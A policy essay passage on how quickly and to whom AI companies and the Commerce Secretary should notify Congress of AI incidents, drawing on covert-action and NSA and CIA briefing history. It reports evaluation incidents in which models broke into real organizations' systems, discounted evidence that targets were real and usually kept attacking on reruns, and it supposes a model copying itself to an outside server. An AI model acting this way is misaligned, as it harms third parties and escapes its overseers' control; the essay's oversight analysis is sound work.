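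With a 48-hour limit, the committees would have heard by January 19, about four weeks before the first delivery under the finding. They could have asked why the government was secretly selling weapons to a country it was urging its allies not to arm. They probably would not have learned that officials were diverting profits to Nicaraguan rebels, because that was not in the finding. A deadline that began with the finding also would not have covered the shipments that went through Israel in 1985.

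An administration determined to keep the secret might have ignored a 48-hour limit as well. But it would have had to claim that the Constitution allowed the President to disregard a clear statute, which would have been much harder than arguing about the meaning of one word.

In March 1988, the Senate voted 71 to 19 for a bill with a 48-hour limit, but the House never voted on its own version. Senator William Cohen and others tried again in 1989, but dropped the fixed limit after President George H. W. Bush promised notice within a few days, so the vaguer wording stayed.

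Supporters of the vaguer wording had a reasonable case, since the secret rescue of six Americans from Tehran in 1980 took much longer than two days. A law with a fixed limit can allow a short extension in such cases, for reasons given in writing, and set a final deadline that can't be extended.

The White House's October demand for immediate disclosure of AI incidents is as vague as the 1980 Act, since it did not specify how many days would count as a delay or when the count would begin. Anthropic, which had taken nine days to tell the police about the false tip, could argue that it needed the time to investigate, while officials could argue that "immediately" meant the same afternoon. Since a company has no constitutional power to keep secrets from Congress, a statute that set a deadline in hours and specified when the count began would settle most such disputes.

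### Early notice and accurate notice

A very short deadline produces less reliable reports. Anthropic, for example, published its account of its July incidents quickly and then corrected it.

Anthropic identified three break-ins on July 24 and disclosed them publicly six days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behavior matches what their developers intend). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and a mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. The company was also somewhat reassured that its latest model had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real.

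By September 9, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and no longer accepted the models' statements that they believed everything was simulated. It now thought they had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. When researchers reran the latest model from various points in its attack, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck. Anthropic said its search and first analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

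A senator who relied on the July account would have known which models were involved and that they had broken into three organizations' systems. The senator might also have concluded that better-isolated test environments would solve the problem. Anthropic believes better isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have changed how the models behaved. The company undercounted the incidents, but its errors were mostly in how it explained them.

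Waiting for the better account would have delayed notice until 47 days after the discovery, and even that account was not final, because METR's independent investigation had not yet begun. If a law let companies wait until they were certain, some would never report. But early notice has drawbacks. A member may publicly repeat a mistake from the notice, and the correction will get less attention. After several false alarms, members may stop reading the notices. Early notice may also take engineers away from containing the incident, because the same engineers are needed to explain it.

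Staged reporting reduces these drawbacks by having companies provide different information at different times. In the first notice, a company reports only what it can already establish, such as what happened and whether it is continuing. It adds to or corrects that notice in later updates and explains the cause in a final report. The EU's code of practice follows this pattern, and Moran's bill also provides for later reports.

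The first notice should probably leave out the company's theory of the cause, or at least mark it as provisional. It should give the dates when the event began, when anyone at the company first saw a sign of it, when the company confirmed it, and when it stopped. Legislators could then see which part of a delay was the company's fault.

Moran's bill could leave congressional leaders relying on a mistaken report for a month. Suppose a company reports that its model may have copied itself to an outside server. The Secretary has 48 hours to tell the ten congressional leaders. Three days later, the company discovers that a faulty log caused the alarm and files a supplemental report, which the Secretary has 30 days to pass on. If instead the first report is reassuring and the supplement is alarming, it isn't clear that the 48-hour rule would apply to the supplement. Congress could fix both problems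 by giving important corrections the same deadline as the report they correct.

### Decisions that could turn on a few days

Congress usually takes months or years to pass a law, so for most legislation it doesn't matter whether a report arrives in three days or nine. A committee drafting a bill over the winter can use the report just as well six days later.

A delay of a few days matters much more shortly before a vote. Negotiators often add AI provisions to the annual defense bill, which usually passes in December. If a developer discovered a serious danger the week before the final vote, leaders who heard within three days could try to change the bill, but those who heard on the ninth day might have to wait a year for the next one. A short delay also matters more in the last days before a long recess.

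Members may also want to ask a company to delay training or releasing a model. Casar noted in September that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished its review. Companies can refuse such requests, but members need to ask before a model is released if they want its release delayed.

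New models also appear quickly. Anthropic introduced four versions of Mythos (the preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2) between April and early November 2026, or about one every ten weeks. A nine-day delay is tolerable because it takes up about an eighth of that time, but a yearly total could describe a model that the company had already replaced five times.

For a dangerous capability, the release date therefore matters more than the number of days since discovery. Suppose a company discovers on a Monday that its new model can attack power grids, and releases the model that Friday. Under Moran's bill, the company could wait until the next Monday to tell the Secretary, who could wait until Wednesday to tell congressional leaders. The leaders would then hear five days after the public got the model, even though everyone had met the deadline.

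Congress could require notice by the normal deadline or before release, whichever came first. The covert action law similarly ordinarily requires notice before an action begins. Congress could apply the same rule to a company's use of a model for its own research, because some dangers arise well before release. A company could still send its notice an hour before release, so the law would need to set a minimum interval, such as three working days. That would delay some releases slightly, but it would give members time to respond before the model was public.

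## Whether legislators who are told can act

Notice that arrives before a model's release gives legislators time to respond, but only if they can do something with that time. The argument that notification makes companies and officials accountable has five steps:

1. Someone tells the legislators, accurately.
2. They understand what they have heard.
3. They are free to consult people who can advise them.
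4. They have a power that bears on the problem.
5. They use it.

A notification law by itself secures at most the first of the five steps. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Two secret programs from George W. Bush's presidency show how the argument can fail even when officials give notice.

### The surveillance briefings

In October 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept, without warrants, international communications of people in the United States whom it linked to al-Qaeda. The inspectors general of five agencies later reviewed the program in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). By the NSA's count, its directors gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, 17 of them before *The New York Times* revealed the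 program in December 2005.

It is less certain how much the members understood. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee when the program began, recalled a briefing about technical changes in international surveillance that "seemed fairly mechanical", according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*. The Senate's Democratic leaders, Tom Daschle and then Harry Reid, said officials had withheld important details from them. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, insisted in HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* that he had made sure members grasped the program's scope.

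The best evidence from the time is a letter that Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney on July 17, 2003, the day of a briefing. Rockefeller said he was neither a technician nor an attorney and that the security restrictions kept him from consulting his staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities". According to the Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, he wrote by hand because he could not show the text even to a typist. He kept a sealed copy and released it only after the program became public.

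The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. Rockefeller answered that he had raised his concerns with Cheney and others from the first day. Roberts also said nothing had prevented Rockefeller from acting, because senators have many ways to influence the executive branch. When reporters asked the White House press secretary how members could have acted on the briefings, he replied, "You should ask members of Congress that question."

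Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could probably have pressed harder in private. But most of a senator's power comes from persuading other senators, and nearly all of them knew nothing about the program. Secrecy also makes it harder to cut off funding. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Gang of Eight could try to stop a covert action by urging the intelligence committees not to replenish the CIA's contingency fund, but they would first have to tell those committees about the operation.

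By March 2004, Justice Department lawyers had concluded that parts of the program lacked legal support, and the department would not approve its renewal. That month, Cheney and other officials called the Gang of Eight to the White House to explain the impasse, but invited nobody from the Justice Department. The leaders had to keep the program secret. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, said their consensus was that the program should continue. Daschle, Rockefeller and House minority leader Nancy Pelosi denied this. The inspectors general did not interview the leaders, so it remains unclear whether there was a consensus. Bush renewed the program the day after the meeting.

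The restrictions caused similar trouble inside the executive branch. Until May 2003, only one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, knew about the program, and he wrote the opinions supporting it. When other lawyers gained access, they found serious legal and factual errors in his work. Several senior officials came close to resigning, and Bush agreed to change parts of the program. Seventeen briefings for legislators had produced no comparable result. The lawyers had expertise, access to the documents and the power to withhold approval, while the legislators had none of these.

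Congress could debate the NSA's surveillance program once it became public, but the White House still resisted. In June 2006, Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, complained that Vice President Cheney had called other Republicans on the committee, without telling him, to block hearings (The New York Sun's *Specter Letter Accuses Cheney Of Violating Surveillance Statute*). Congress rewrote the surveillance law in 2007 and 2008 and largely authorized what the NSA had been doing, which shows that legislators who can act may decide to approve.

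### The interrogation briefings

Members at least heard about the surveillance program early, but the CIA's interrogation program had problems with disclosure from the start. In April 2002 the agency told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had no current plans to develop a detention facility, although it was already holding a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in one it had set up abroad. *The Senate's torture report shows how hamstrung Congressional oversight of the intelligence* (Kibbe, 2014) takes this example from the committee's study of the program, whose summary the Senate published in December 2014.

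The CIA began using its harshest methods on Abu Zubaydah in August 2002. It briefed the House committee's leaders in early September and the Senate committee's leaders in late September, nearly two months after it began using the methods. According to the CIA's draft record, those at the House briefing questioned whether the methods were legal. A CIA legal official deleted that sentence from the draft. The committees had no record of their own to compare it with, because the CIA's ground rules did not allow them to keep one.

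Graham then asked several times for more information. In internal emails, CIA officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap". Knowing he would leave the committee in January 2003, they delayed further briefings until he had gone, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014).

Rockefeller fared little better when he became vice chairman that month. He recalled in *Additional Views* that the CIA rejected his questions and at times would not let him consult his counsel. He tried to start an investigation, but others blocked it. In 2005 the CIA refused to give him more than 100 documents that its inspector general had cited.

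The full Senate Intelligence Committee first heard about the CIA's interrogation methods on September 6, 2006, the day Bush announced the program to the public. Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, told the Senate that CIA director Hayden had presented the methods as minimally harmful. In December 2007, the committee learned from a newspaper that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations two years earlier. Hayden testified that destroying them was acceptable partly because Congress had never asked for the tapes, but the committee had not known they existed.

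The committee made progress once its staff could read original documents. Hayden offered the CIA's cables as a substitute for the tapes. Rockefeller, now chairman, and Kit Bond, the Republican vice chairman, each sent two staff members to review the cables. By early 2009 the staff had compiled a summary that differed starkly from Hayden's testimony, and the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. The investigation covered 6.3 million pages and took almost four years. It established what had happened, but it came too late to stop the methods, which President Obama had already banned in January 2009.

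The CIA and the committee's Republicans disputed the study. Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014) reported that CIA director John Brennan disagreed with the study's account of how the agency had briefed Congress. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) objected that the investigators had interviewed no witnesses and had written with a strong bias. They also found, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Shorter GOP Intelligence*, that the CIA had given the committee information in hearings, briefings and notifications before September 2002. Feinstein replied that a criminal investigation had made new interviews impractical, and that her staff had used records of interviews by the CIA's inspector general.

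Members also disagreed with each other about what the CIA had told them. In 2009 Pelosi, who had attended the first House briefing, said the CIA had told her it was not using waterboarding. Porter Goss, the Republican chairman at the same briefing, said members had understood that the CIA would use the methods it described. The CIA also said it had briefed Graham on four dates. Graham, who kept detailed notebooks, found that he had attended a briefing on only one of those dates, and the CIA conceded the error.

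Nobody can now settle what officials said in briefings that left no reliable record, but some of the study's most serious findings do not depend on anyone's memory. The evidence on Graham's unanswered requests comes from the CIA's own emails. The Republican minority, defending Hayden, wrote that he was the only director to brief every member of the oversight committees on the program, and he did not become director until 2006. Senator Mark Udall, in views published with Rockefeller's, reported that the CIA's general counsel had acknowledged that the agency's efforts to inform the committees "fell well short" of current standards.

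Even the legal basis for limiting the briefings was unclear. FAS (2009) noted that Hayden said the interrogation program began as a covert action, but Dennis Blair, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, had said it was not one. If Blair was right, the Gang of Eight option did not apply and the agency should have kept both full committees informed.

### Whether notice makes legislators complicit

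Critics think that notifying only a few legislators can be worse than notifying none. Officials brief those few in secret and forbid them to seek advice. When the program becomes public, officials cite the briefings as evidence that Congress knew and agreed. Members who kept quiet then have a reason to oppose an investigation, since it might embarrass them too. Rockefeller described the CIA briefings as "a box checking exercise" that let the administration claim to have fully briefed Congress. Kibbe observes that officials treated the briefings as consent without mentioning that the members had no veto.

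The history supports part of this charge. Gonzales used the March 2004 meeting to argue that congressional leaders had supported the surveillance program, and in 2009 Republicans used Pelosi's briefing to blunt Democratic criticism of the interrogations. But the charge also predicts that informed members will avoid an investigation, and Rockefeller began one as soon as he had the power. Notifying him while he was in the minority helped later, because he already knew what to investigate when he became chairman in 2007.

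The main reply is that notice deters reckless plans, because officials who must describe a plan to outsiders will think harder about it. This is plausible but nearly impossible to measure, since a plan that nobody proposes leaves no trace. There is better evidence that objections have changed or stopped plans that officials did propose:

- In the winter of 1982–83, the CIA told both intelligence committees of a plan to overthrow the military ruler of Suriname. Members objected, and the administration dropped it.
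- In 1988 the Senate committee objected to a plan to support a coup against Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, because the plotters might kill him. The Reagan administration backed down.
- In 2004 *Time* magazine reported that the Bush administration had scaled back a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's elections after members, including Pelosi, protested. Seymour Hersh later reported in *The New Yorker* that the effort had continued by other means.

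In 1976 Congress also cut off money for the CIA's operation in Angola. These cases show that informed legislators are not always powerless, but they don't prove that the legislators were right. After a coup against Noriega failed in 1989, officials in the next administration complained that the Senate committee's restrictions had limited what they could do, and the United States invaded Panama two months later.

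In the Suriname and Panama cases, full committees with their own staff heard about a plan that had not yet gone ahead. A few leaders heard about the interrogation program after the CIA had started it, and they could consult almost nobody. The complicity objection is therefore convincing against late notice to a few leaders, but much weaker against notice that reaches a whole committee in time.

### What Congress could do after an AI notice

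Suppose a company reports that its new model can attack power grids, and plans to release the model in ten days. The legislators who hear about this would have several options:

| Action | Who can start it | How soon it could work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call or write to the company or the Secretary of Commerce | Any recipient | The same day | Neither has to agree |
| Delay a presidential nominee | Any senator | Days | Puts pressure only on the administration |
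| Hold a hearing | Usually the committee chair | About a week, or sooner for good cause | A witness may refuse to come without a subpoena |
| Issue a subpoena | The chair or a committee majority | Days to issue, but possibly years to enforce | The recipient may fight it in court |
| Restrict agency spending | Both houses and the President | Usually the next spending bill | Companies train models with their own money |
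| Pass an emergency law | Both houses and the President | Days at best, usually months | A filibuster or veto can stop it |

Only the first few could do much within ten days, and none of those could legally stop the release. Enforcing a subpoena can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. An AI company would find a subpoena harder to resist because it could not claim executive privilege, but it would need to delay only a few weeks to get past the release date.

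Spending bans are also less useful here than for covert action, because frontier developers don't need federal money to train their models. Congress could stop agencies from buying a model, which might worry a company with large government contracts but would not stop the company from selling the model to other customers.

Congress could pass a law to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, and it can legislate quickly. It authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but every member knew about those attacks. If only ten leaders received a confidential notice about the model, they would have to persuade hundreds of colleagues to vote for an emergency law without telling them why it was needed.

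Congress could not avoid this problem by letting the recipients block a release. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision, because Congress must legislate through bills that both houses pass and present to the President. That requirement would also bar ten leaders from blocking a release by vote.

In an emergency, legislators could help most by pressing someone who already has the power to act. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could use existing law to restrict access to a model, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend one. A call from the Speaker might persuade a hesitant Secretary to act, or at least force an explanation. Notice to Congress is therefore more valuable if an agency has emergency powers. Without them, a notice would mainly help legislators write better laws for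 later models.

### Eight from one party, two from the other

The party balance of the recipients affects whether any of them will want to challenge the administration. The Gang of Eight always has four members from each party. The recipients under the AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House, include six committee chairs but no ranking members, so a party that controls both houses has eight of the ten recipients. When each party controls one house, the split is five to five.

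If the bill had been law in 2026, eight Republicans and two Democrats would have received notices from a Republican administration. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and one of the most persistent questioners of the administration's AI policy, would not have received one. When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the numbers will reverse, and the senior Republicans on all six committees will not receive notices. This may give Moran, a Republican, a new reason to amend the bill.

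The imbalance could do harm whichever party holds the eight places. If it is the President's party, most recipients have a political reason not to embarrass the administration. If it is the other party, the administration may suspect that recipients will use any notice against it politically, and so tell them as little as possible. The two minority leaders would still receive the notices, and both are powerful, but they are responsible for every subject before Congress, whereas a ranking member has committee staff who know the field.

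Adding the six ranking members would make 16 recipients, always eight from each party. This would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but each committee would have someone from the other party who could contradict a false account of what officials had told its leaders. That member might also later become chair, as Rockefeller did.

### If the Secretary does not pass a report on

Moran's bill would fine a company that failed to report, but would not penalize a Secretary of Commerce who failed to inform Congress. Legislators might also have trouble detecting the omission, since they wouldn't expect a notice about a report they didn't know existed.

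The Secretary could, without openly breaking the law, play down a report or treat it as incomplete and wait for a supplement. A company that did not want attention would have little reason to object.

Legislators who found out that a required notice was never sent could try to sue, but a court might dismiss the case. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over an injury to the institution as a whole. A house of Congress has a better chance when it votes to sue, but that depends on the majority. Congress would do better to design the law so that missing notices are discovered than to rely on lawsuits.

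Every three months, the Commerce Department's inspector general could check the reports received against the notices sent and tell the committees about any gap. An auditor found the FDIC's late notices this way. But a President can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A quarterly check would also be too slow for an emergency.

A short notice sent directly by the company would be faster, because members would know within hours that the Secretary had something to tell them. Moran's bill does not forbid companies from sending one voluntarily, but its use restriction might not cover a separate notice to Congress. Congress could extend the restriction to these notices and require companies to send them.

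### Giving recipients something to work with

The surveillance and interrogation cases suggest several other changes, most of them easy to make. The most important is to let recipients seek advice. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that members who received restricted briefings could not take notes, consult their counsel or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said officials had "called the shots" about who could attend, according to Rollins and Lange.

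Moran's bill does not specify whether recipients may consult their staff or tell their committees. It lets the Commerce Department write confidentiality procedures, and a cautious department might use them to impose the same restrictions Harman described. The bill could prevent this by giving each recipient an explicit right to consult a named lawyer and a named technical expert, both cleared in advance.

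Finding experts may be harder than getting them security clearances. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. The Government Accountability Office now has a technology team that could lend specialists to the committees, and Congress could also hire its own, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. A few people who could read a test report and ask what the company had left out would probably help more than sending the report to ten more people.

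Recipients also need a clear right to inform their full committees in closed session, so that they do not stay silent merely out of custom. An AI law could let any recipient share the basic facts of a notice with the committee after a few days. Members could then vote on a subpoena, a spending limit or a bill with some idea of why it mattered.

The law should also make it harder to ignore legislators' questions or rewrite the record of what they were told. Graham's requests lapsed when he left the committee, so questions should belong to the committee. Each should carry a deadline for a written answer. Each committee should also keep its own notes of every briefing. A recipient who objects should be able to attach a written dissent, which the full committee would see once the restriction ended. Rockefeller had no such procedure and had to improvise with a sealed envelope. The law could also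 state that receiving a notice does not imply approval, which would weaken the argument that silence meant consent.

A law can make it harder for legislators to do nothing about a notice, though it cannot make them care. The House and Senate could adopt rules requiring a committee to hold a closed meeting within ten days of an urgent notice if the chair or ranking member asked for one. A chair who wanted to protect the administration could still refuse to issue a subpoena, but would have to do so in front of colleagues who had read the notice.
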